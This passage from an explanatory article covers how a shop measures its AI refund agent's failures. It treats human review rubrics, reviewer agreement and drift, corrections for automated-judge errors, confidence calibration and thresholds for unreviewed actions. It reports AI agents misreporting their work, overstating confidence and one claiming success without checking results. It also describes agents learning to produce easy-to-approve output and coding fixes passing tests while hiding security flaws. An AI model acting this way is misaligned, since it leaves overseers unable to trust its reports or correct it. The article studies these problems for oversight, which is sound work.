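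| **Delay** | Minutes for one complaint, but possibly weeks before a pattern is clear | Seconds for an error, days for a reopened ticket, and much longer for a fault nobody has thought to search for | Until the next scheduled review |
| **Cost** | Low to collect, but engineers must find the cause | Low per trace, but false alarms take time to investigate | High per task: 50 hours for 600 reviews at five minutes each |
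| **Bias** | Depends on who responds, and favours outcomes that please customers | Favours failures that leave a recognisable sign | Little selection bias if the sample is random, but reviewers can make mistakes |
| **Failures it can catch** | Missing payments, refunds that are too small, confusing explanations | Tool errors, loops, mismatches with payment records, every repeat of a known fault | Refunds that break policy, convincing but wrong explanations, failures that customers never noticed |
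| **Failures it tends to miss** | Refunds that are too large, and wrongful refusals that customers believe | Wrong decisions in runs that look normal | Very rare failures, and facts missing from the records |

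## How are human verdicts made reliable, and how do they correct automated judges?

The calculations so far have assumed that clerks recognise every failure they read. Real reviewers disagree, get tired and change their minds about what counts as a failure. The shop uses the clerks' verdicts both to estimate the failure rate and to measure how often its automated judge is wrong, so the clerks' mistakes affect both results.

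### From notes to a rubric

Reviewers can't start with a complete list of failures, since nobody has seen them all. They begin by reading traces and writing a short note on whatever went wrong in each, a step that researchers call open coding. They then group similar notes into failure types, and turn each type into a question that a reviewer can answer with pass or fail. These questions form the rubric. For the refund agent, it could begin like this:

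| Note on a trace | Failure type | Rubric question |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunded 50, but the customer had a voucher and paid 40" | Wrong amount | Does the refund equal what the customer paid for the items? |
| "Says the money is on its way, but there's no payment" | Missing payment | Does the payment record match the agent's message? |
| "Refused as too late, but counted from the order date, not the delivery date" | Wrongful refusal | If the agent refused, does a rule in the policy require it? |
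| "Refunded a gift card, which we never do" | Forbidden refund | Does the policy allow the refund? |

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) used this procedure to study coding agents whose repairs passed the tests but left security flaws. The researchers stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. That is a sensible stopping point, but it doesn't prove the list is complete. By the rule of three, if 100 failed traces show no new type, unseen types could still make up about 3% of failures. For the refund agent, that would be 117 failures a month.

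Pass/fail questions capture less detail than a score from 1 to 5, but they make disagreements easier to resolve. Two clerks who give a trace 3 and 4 may just use the scale differently. If one passes the refund amount and the other fails it, they can look up what the customer paid. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tested how agents that operate a computer recover from errors, annotators marked every rubric item as pass or fail and cited the steps that supported each label. A third annotator settled disagreements.

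### Why the criteria keep shifting

People often find out what they want only by grading outputs, which makes it hard to write the rubric first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem "criteria drift". They built a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and then picks the automated checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that extracted names and other entities from tweets.

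Five of the nine participants changed their criteria. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the ones they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant also twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

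Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria if they had graded for longer, because the criteria adapted to the outputs, so a new model or prompt could shift them again. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. But a study of nine people doing one task can't show how long the drift lasts.

A much larger study found evidence that people's standards change over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can also vote that both are bad. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became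 harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The ranking was steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

Arena's voters have no rubric, so trained clerks may drift less. But drift may also explain some of the complaints about Codex, since users who have grown used to better models may judge an unchanged one more harshly. It can also distort evaluations of systems that developers tune to people's ratings. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected a second wave of ratings for drift before testing whether the tuned system had really improved.

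The shop can detect such drift by mixing some old traces into each month's review. Suppose clerks start to fail correct refunds that come with a wrong explanation, which make up 1% of tasks. The measured failure rate rises from 3.9% to 4.9%, although the agent hasn't changed. If the clerks also fail about 1% of old traces that they used to pass, the shop knows the standard has moved. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a similar correction, adjusting the verdicts on each unchanged model using the monthly change in verdicts on the others. This cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

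### How far do reviewers agree?

Suppose two clerks grade the same 100 traces independently:

| | Clerk B passes | Clerk B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Clerk A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 traces, which sounds good. But each clerk passes 90% of the traces, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the clerks achieve:

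κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is so low because both clerks failed only 5 of the 15 traces that at least one of them failed.

Kappa depends on how common failures are, so it isn't always comparable between samples. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% of another's, with a higher kappa of 0.88. Some researchers therefore use an adjusted version called PABAK, which for pass/fail verdicts is twice the agreement minus 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement and a PABAK of 0.85 for three experts who reviewed 25 traces. The two clerks would have a PABAK of 0.80, even though they rarely agree on failures. The shop would do best to report all four counts alongside any single score.

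Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. Reviewers in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* agreed on 89–99% of runs when deciding whether the agent had completed the task. In the long traces that Zhang and colleagues studied, pairs of annotators agreed on which part of the system was responsible for a failure only 66% of the time, and they agreed on the exact step even less often. The comparison is rough because the traces differ, but it is a reason to record the clerk's verdict on the refund separately from their opinion about where the run went wrong.

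Clerks who always agree can still make the same mistakes. When failures are rare, a small error rate on successful refunds can noticeably inflate the failure estimate. Wrongly failing 1% of the 96,100 successful refunds would add 961 false failures to the monthly estimate. A senior colleague should therefore check some of the failures both clerks agree on, as well as their disagreements.

### Long traces, deference and fatigue

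The five minutes assumed for a refund review may be too optimistic. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, needed about 20 minutes for each trace from a customer-service benchmark. At that pace, the shop's 600 monthly reviews would take 200 hours. The failed traces in *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines agents that search for information, average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. *SearchAuditor* describes reading each one in full without guidance as too slow, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest suspicious passages, which annotators then checked, corrected or discarded.

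This kind of help can make reviewers defer to the machine. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators were significantly more likely to agree on a label when the interface had filled in a model's suggestions. The suggestions may have been good, or the annotators may have accepted them without much thought, and agreement alone can't show which. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found less reason to worry. Two annotators who labeled emotions in short texts agreed only slightly less when they couldn't see the model's labels, and took about 50% longer, so the researchers left the labels visible.

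When the shop measures the judge, clerks shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first, because a clerk who copies them makes the judge look perfect. For this reason, the human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, did not see the judge's output. The shop should also shuffle the flagged and unflagged tasks together so that clerks can't guess the verdict from the order. Once a clerk has recorded a verdict, the judge's notes can help them find the faulty step.

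Fatigue is harder to detect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) checked three annotators for "autopilot" behaviour, meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. For two of the annotators, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This test would not suit the refund agent, because a random sample contains about 25 successes for every failure, so even an attentive clerk may pass 25 refunds in a row.

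Even attentive reviewers can miss defects if they check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent to write short functions. Some of the agent's solutions had a defect that made the visible tests fail, while others had a "silent" defect that those tests didn't catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a similar experiment with 36 people. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault. The refund rubric should therefore require clerks to check the payment record and the policy as well as the agent's message.

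### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these weaknesses grow over time and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of the work, and so are less prepared when it fails. Agents worsen this by producing long streams of actions and repeatedly asking for approval, until tired people approve whatever sounds plausible. If developers train on those approvals as signs of success, the agent may become better at producing work that is easy to approve, which makes the next reviewer's job even harder.

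In a related model, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited budget and compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second has more oversight but can be less safe, because each request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without looking. This result comes from the model, not from a study of real reviewers.

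No interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the job. The strongest objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that poor tools are at fault, and that clearer explanations and better records would give reviewers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend tools that group related actions for review and run automatic checks beforehand. But they point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that fatigue wears down, and that an explanation can itself mislead.

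This argument is convincing for people who approve an agent's actions all day, but less so for planned reviews. A clerk who grades finished traces is under less time pressure, has nothing to gain from passing them, and can still handle some refunds without the agent to stay in practice. The argument also rests on a review of earlier research, including self-reports from developers, rather than an experiment that followed reviewers over time.

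The shop can test its own clerks without settling the debate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, or "canaries", among the cases. If a clerk catches 16 of 20 planted failures, the best estimate of their catch rate for real ones is 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the shop would need to combine several months of results. A clerk who misses many may need a break, a different task or more training. The paper warns that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees.

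### Measuring the judge's errors

With reliable human verdicts, the shop can work out how its judge performs. The weighted sample of 600 reviews from the earlier example gives these monthly totals:

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| **Successes** | 7,000 | 89,100 | 96,100 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 3,000 of the 3,900 failures, so its sensitivity is 76.9%. It leaves 89,100 of the 96,100 successes unflagged, so its specificity is 92.7%.

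The weighting matters as much here as it did for the failure rate. In the raw reviews, the judge had flagged 90 of the 93 failures, so an engineer who skipped the weights would report a sensitivity of 97%. The same engineer would report a specificity of only 59%, since 297 of the 507 successes were unflagged. (Many papers on judges also treat a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two terms. The definitions here always treat a failure as the thing to detect.)

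Many automated judges accept bad work too readily. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback.

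Such a judge could look accurate by coincidence. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96%, it would flag 4.8% of the refund tasks, which is close to the true failure rate of 3.9%. But only one in five flagged tasks would be a real failure, and the judge would miss 2,925 of the 3,900 failures. If the agent's failures doubled, the share of tasks it flags would rise only from 4.8% to 5.6%.

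Adding judges helps if the team combines their verdicts well. When AICET took a majority vote of the 14 judge models, the largest error in its estimates of a model's quality fell only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Treating an output as invalid when at least four judges rejected it reduced the error to 2.8%. A statistical model of each judge's errors, fitted to human labels for five models' feedback, reduced it to 1.2%, but the labeling took about 200 hours.

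Other judges are too strict. The judge in *Beyond Final Answers* found 92.2% of the hallucinations that people had identified, but about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. A team therefore has to measure its own judge's errors rather than assume that it is lenient.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not fix the problem either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with one model's answers and 32.2% with another's. Some of the reversed rubrics may have been imperfect because a small language model wrote them, though the researchers checked their quality by hand. Even so, the shop should compare the judge's verdicts with the clerks' again after any change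 to the rubric.

### Correcting the failure rate

The shop can use sensitivity and specificity to turn the judge's flag rate into an estimate of the true failure rate. The judge's flags come from two groups: failures that it catches and successes that it flags by mistake. If f is the true failure rate:

flag rate = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives:

f = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

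Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the refund example, the flag rate is 10%:

f = (0.100 + 0.927 − 1) / (0.769 + 0.927 − 1) ≈ 3.9%

If the judge flags 12% of tasks next month and its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the corrected failure rate is about 6.8%. The flag rate has risen by two points, but the failure rate has risen by almost three, because the judge catches only some of the new failures. A manager who looked only at the flags would see a 20% increase, when failures had risen by more than 70%.

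The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to failures. The refund judge's J is 0.70. Because the formula divides by J, measurement errors distort the result more as J approaches zero.

### Why a few failures matter so much

The sensitivity estimate of 76.9% depends heavily on the three failures that clerks found among 300 unflagged tasks, because each represents 300 failures that the judge missed. If the clerks had found two, the sensitivity would be 83.3% and the corrected rate for the new month would be 6.2%. If they had found four, the figures would be 71.4% and 7.3%.

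Chance could easily cause a bigger difference. Three failures in 300 reviews of unflagged tasks are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.2% to 2.9%. The judge's sensitivity could therefore lie between 54% and 94%, and the new month's failure rate between 5.5% and 9.9%. If the judge hasn't changed, the shop can be fairly sure that the agent got worse, but not how much worse.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the random variation in which outputs the judge scored. They simulated a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals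 contained it about 95% of the time. They were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

The same paper recommends using a small pilot set to decide how to divide the human labels between failures and successes. The team labels, for example, ten of each to see which kind of error the judge makes more often, then collects more labels of the kind that adds more uncertainty. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, which limits its use here. For the shop's 600 labels, it gives a split of 99 failures and 501 successes, but the best split, calculated directly, is about 37 and 563. A random sample, with about 23 failures, is almost as precise as the best split.

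A team that wants more failures to measure the judge's sensitivity has to sample both flagged and unflagged tasks and weight the results. The judge caught every failure among the flagged tasks by definition, so using only those would make its sensitivity appear to be 100%.

### Is the judge worth using?

If clerks must label hundreds of tasks anyway, the shop could ignore the judge and estimate the failure rate from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge would give a more precise estimate with the same number of human labels, assuming that it can score unlimited outputs. To meet that standard when half of all outputs fail, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both. At the refund agent's failure rate of 3.9%, it needs about 97%. In their poster for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they report that none of the judges they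 evaluated on Chatbot Arena had yet reached the level needed there.

An approach called prediction-powered inference, which rests on the same idea as Kim's method described earlier, makes better use of the same labels. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it corrects the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the human and the judge on the reviewed tasks:

estimate = judge's rate on all tasks + (human rate − judge's rate on reviewed tasks)

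Suppose clerks review 600 random tasks and find 24 failures (4.0%), while the judge flags 63 of the same tasks (10.5%). The judge flags 10% of all tasks, so the sample contains slightly more flagged tasks than usual, and the clerks' 4.0% is probably a little high. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 10% + 4.0% − 10.5% = 3.5%.

With a judge this noisy, the plain version corrects too much. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's term by a weight that reflects how closely its verdicts follow the clerks'. For the refund judge, the best weight is about 0.29, which gives 4.0% + 0.29 × (10% − 10.5%) ≈ 3.9%.

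The table compares the methods for 600 random reviews, using the refund agent's true rates:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge corrected with sensitivity and specificity | 1.57 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.12 points |
| Clerks' verdicts alone | 0.79 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.71 points |

The first method does badly because a one-point error in specificity adds or removes 961 false alarms. Only the tuned version does better than the clerks alone, and it has the same precision as the earlier stratified sample of 60 flagged and 540 unflagged tasks.

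Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering of the three judge-based methods holds in large samples whenever the human labels are a random subset. They also tested the ordering on votes on three pairs of models, with human labels for 10% of the votes. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide, compared with 76–96 points for the sensitivity-and-specificity correction, and a 96-point interval gives almost no information. Raw judge scores did worst, because for some pairs their intervals never contained the true value.

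The two papers recommend different methods largely because they address different situations. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that people label a random part of the same data that the judge scores, and leave differences between the labelled and scored data to future work. Lee and colleagues consider labels collected earlier and reused on new data in which the failure rate may differ. In their simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased when the failure rate changed, while the sensitivity-and-specificity formula did not. The tuned method is the better choice for a shop that reviews tasks every month. The formula is more useful between reviews, when the only new information is the flag rate.

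*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a third option, which builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. It may suit a team that has few labels but good reason to believe its judge's error rates fall within those limits.

### When the judge or the agent changes

The sensitivity-and-specificity formula works on new data only if the judge still makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. The jump in flags from 10% to 12% can mean very different things, depending on what has stayed the same:

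| What the shop assumes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | 6.8% |
| The failure rates among flagged and unflagged tasks are still 30% and 1% | 4.5% |
| The agent and the judge's sensitivity are unchanged, but its specificity fell from 92.7% to 90.6% | 3.9% |

In the last case, the company that supplies the judge's model may have updated it without notice. The shop would then waste time looking for a fault in an agent that is working correctly.

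New reviews can quickly distinguish between these explanations. If the agent really fails 6.8% of the time, about 130 of 300 randomly chosen flagged tasks should be failures, compared with about 75 if only the judge has become stricter. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a difference that large.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) catches such changes automatically by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of examples with human labels. Because the examples and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can alter its scores by more than chance. If the shop kept 1,000 randomly chosen successes in such a set, the fall in specificity would raise false alarms from about 73 to 94.

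Frequent checks can produce false alarms. Li found that a common method, which runs a standard statistical test each time a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, because each test's small chance of a false alarm adds up over hundreds of tests. Li's alternative accumulates evidence in a way that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm low, however often the team checks. It detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system that the judge was scoring. When a stricter prompt also distorted the main quality scores, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

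Changes to the agent can be as troublesome as changes to the judge. If the shop measures the judge's errors on the current version of the agent and reuses them for the next, the correction can make the results less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but both judges tested were much worse at grading its answers. Correcting the two models' scores with shared error rates put the better model 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that ruled out a tie. The uncorrected scores also put it behind, but by only 12 or 13 points.

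Fiedler recommends estimating Youden's J separately for each model and treating a large difference as a warning. A small difference doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. On mathematics questions, the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two models that were practically tied. The shop would therefore need to label a new sample of tasks whenever it uses the judge to compare two versions of the agent.

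A fixed set of examples can also miss a change in what counts as a failure. In the earlier example, the shop changed its returns policy while the judge kept applying the old one. The judge itself hadn't changed, so its scores on the old examples would look normal. But failures had risen to 5,700 a month and the judge still caught only 3,000, so its sensitivity had fallen to 53%. With flags steady at 10%, the formula would still give a failure rate of 3.9% when the true rate was 5.7%. The random checks of unflagged tasks described earlier would reveal the missed failures, provided that clerks graded them under the new policy.

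## How do findings change when the agent acts alone?

The shop can use corrected verdicts to work out how often its agent fails on average. To decide whether the agent should handle a particular task alone, the shop also needs to know how likely that task is to fail and how much a failure and a clerk's review would each cost.

### When a review is worth its cost

Consider the shop's 10,000 damaged-item claims a month, which need more judgement than most refund tasks and fail more often. A wrong decision costs the shop $50 on average. A clerk can check the agent's decision before it takes effect for $4. The agent should act alone when:

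chance of failure × cost of failure < cost of review

The limit is therefore $4/$50, or 8%. At a 5% risk, acting alone costs an average of $2.50 per claim, less than the $4 review. At a 12% risk, it costs $6. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces such rules to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, where the threshold depends on the costs and not on the model.

The 8% limit assumes that clerks catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, each review prevents less harm and the limit rises to 4/(0.8 × 50), or 10%. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected, the limit would be 59% and almost no review would be worthwhile.

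The risk of failure alone isn't always enough to decide what to do. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though only one can still be rescued. If the customer left out an order number, the agent can ask for it, but a clerk can do much less once the agent has paid the wrong person.

### Where an agent's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. This adds only a line of output, but the answers are often far too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then had the same models inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct:

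| Model | Average estimate | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. The models also separated successes from failures slightly better when they had read only the task and the existing code than when they had also seen the proposed solution. That difference could be due to chance, or plausible-looking solutions may have made the models more confident.

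A newer model had the same problem. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 questions that required searching for information. It answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a smaller model from 2024, but its confidence was further from its real success rate. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" without first checking its results. Its average score at the time was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

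Another method is to run the agent several times on the same task and count how often it reaches the same decision. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the shop would have to disable the payment tool to avoid paying ten refunds. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. When Kaddour's team asked three models to predict results before the work began, the models all agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

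A third option is to train a separate predictor on past traces and their outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases its estimate on the whole run, because the final action may look fine even after an earlier mistake. A predictor for the refund agent could factor in failed lookups or a switch between two orders.

When an agent gives a confidence for each step, the team has to combine them into one figure. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways to do this, which are taking the last value, the average or the lowest. Multiplying the confidences can mislead even when each one is accurate, because the steps may depend on each other. For example, if two steps each succeed half the time, the product is 25%. But if both depend on the same order record being right, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance that both succeed is 50%.

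### Testing confidence against outcomes

To test the refund agent's stated confidence, clerks review 200 randomly chosen claims from each of three bands:

| Stated confidence | Claims a month | Average risk implied | Failures in 200 reviews | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 1,000 | 20% | 50 | 25% |
| 90–95% | 2,000 | 7.5% | 24 | 12% |
| Above 95% | 7,000 | 2% | 8 | 4% |

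The shop let the agent handle the middle band alone because its estimated failure rate, 7.5%, was below the 8% limit. With a failure rate of 12%, those claims should go to a clerk. If clerks catch every failure, this change saves $2 per claim, or $4,000 a month. Claims with confidence above 95% fail twice as often as the agent estimates, but they stay with the agent because their 4% failure rate is still below the limit. Correcting the agent's confidence changes who handles a group of tasks only when it moves the group's failure rate across the limit.

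The expected calibration error summarises the gaps between stated and observed rates, weighting each band by its share of claims:

0.1 × |20% − 25%| + 0.2 × |7.5% − 12%| + 0.7 × |2% − 4%| = 2.8 percentage points

Researchers usually write this as 0.028. The result depends on how they choose the bands, and small samples tend to inflate it. It can also hide errors that cancel out. On the same 300 questions, the smaller model Lin and colleagues tested had an overall error of 0.125, but it underestimated its chance of success by 17 points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. In all four tests, they found overconfidence late in the run, when a warning would be most useful.

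Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence close to the outcome. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise hard tasks from the first step, but was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A refund agent with this weakness might learn that requests from customers with two orders are risky without noticing when it has opened the wrong order.

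### Correcting confidence with a fitted curve

The shop could replace the agent's estimate in each band with the observed failure rate. A fitted curve does the same for every confidence level. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Another, isotonic regression, fits a staircase that never goes down, which is more flexible but usually needs more data.

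In the software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it couldn't make the model better at recognising its failures. When comparing one successful and one failed task, the model had given the successful one higher confidence only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a more extreme case, from experiments by Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression cannot reverse an order, so it gave nearly every run the same estimate. The calibration error fell almost to zero, but the estimates became useless for choosing which runs to check.

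Reviews therefore improve calibration faster than they improve ranking. The fitted methods were better calibrated than the raw confidence in about three-quarters of Lin's comparisons with 25 labeled runs, and in almost all of them with 200. More labels did not improve the ranking. The shop should also check whether confidence predicts success better than something simpler, such as the number of steps taken. In two of the three environments where Hathidara trained on recorded runs, step number and text length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence.

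### Setting a limit with conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set a threshold that, unlike a fitted curve, guarantees failures will stay below a chosen level, provided certain conditions hold.

The shop starts with n randomly chosen claims that clerks have reviewed. For each possible threshold, it counts the failures that the agent would have handled alone. It adds one imaginary failure as a margin for the next, unseen claim, then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies:

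(failures handled alone + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

Suppose the shop reviews 500 claims and wants unreviewed failures to make up at most 4% of all claims. If the agent acts alone above 95% confidence, the sample contains 14 such failures. Adding one to both counts gives 15/501, or 3.0%. If it acts alone above 90%, there are 26 failures, and the same calculation gives 27/501, or 5.4%. Of these two thresholds, only 95% meets the shop's limit.

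The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose. It also requires that new claims come from the same mix as the reviewed ones, and that a stricter threshold never increase the quantity the shop is limiting.

That last condition holds for unreviewed failures as a share of all claims, but not for the failure rate among claims the agent handles alone. Suppose the agent is more than 99% confident in 1,000 claims, and 60 of them fail because it misreads one rule. Raising the confidence threshold from 95% to 99% would cut unreviewed failures from 280 to 60 but increase the failure rate among claims it handles alone from 4% to 6%.

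*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this rate by adding an allowance for unstable thresholds. The allowance depends on how far the threshold moves when one reviewed claim is removed. The allowance is about 0.7 percentage points with 500 claims, an 8% limit and a threshold that moves two places in the ranking.

Some limits are impossible to meet without handing over many tasks. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share when each task either succeeds or fails:

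minimum share handed over = (overall failure rate − limit) / (1 − limit)

The damaged-item claims fail 7.7% of the time overall. To lower the failure rate to 4% among the claims the agent handles alone, even a perfect predictor would have to hand over 385 of the 10,000 to clerks. The refund agent has to hand over 3,000 because its confidence ranks claims imperfectly. Better ranking could therefore save clerks far more work than better calibration.

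Kotte also uses stricter tests, which aim for 90% certainty that the failure rate is below the limit. With an observed rate of 4% and a limit of 8%, the simplest test would need about 940 reviews of claims above the threshold. A test that accounts for the outcomes' low variance would need about 420. The shop's 200 reviews are enough for a sensible decision about costs, but too few for either test.

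### What the shop can't learn from escalated tasks

The shop could build its table only because clerks reviewed claims from all three bands. If clerks saw only the claims the agent handed over, the shop would learn nothing about the 7,000 claims above 95%. This is the selective-labels problem, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes as one where human decisions determine whether anyone observes the true outcome.

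D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a small-loans company. The company had repayment records only for loans that its officers had approved. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had defaulted on approved loans that an AI system would have rejected, but had no repayment records for applications that the officers had rejected and the system would have approved.

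Similarly, the shop could learn from clerks' verdicts on escalated claims that its threshold is too strict, but never that it is too loose. The clerks would find about 490 failures in the 3,000 escalated claims. From their records alone, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.9%, if none of the other 7,000 claims failed, to 74.9%, if all of them did. Reviewing 200 random claims from the 7,000 would narrow the range to roughly 6.3–10.3%.

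These reviews cost $800 a month. If clerks check the claims before the agent's decisions take effect, they will also prevent about eight failures worth $400 in total, so the information costs the shop about $400 net.

Software should choose the claims at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the problem gets worse when people base decisions on information that nobody recorded. A clerk might pick a claim because the customer sounded suspicious on the phone, and the shop could not correct for that reason because it would be missing from the data.

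Stopping the agent early creates the same gap. If the agent hands over a claim at step 3, the shop never learns whether the agent would have decided correctly. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such controls during evaluation or correcting for their effect. The shop could let a small random share of these runs continue and hold payment until a clerk checks the result.

### Drift and unstable thresholds

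A threshold that suits October's claims may be wrong in November, when the Christmas returns window opens. When Kotte set thresholds for small and mid-sized open models on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result still failed in the same 14 cases, at every adjustment speed tested. The models' overall error rates were above the limit on the new data, so small adjustments had little chance of working. When the data changed gradually, the same adjustments reduced violations from 60% to 4%, but they require a verdict on every output the model handles alone, and the shop has verdicts on only a sample.

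There is no standard interval for refitting. The shop should collect new reviews whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the refund policy, and send more claims to clerks until it has enough results. Otherwise, a monthly check is reasonable. If the failure rate among claims with confidence above 95% rose from 4% to 10%, the rate in a month's 200 reviews would exceed the 8% limit about four times in five.

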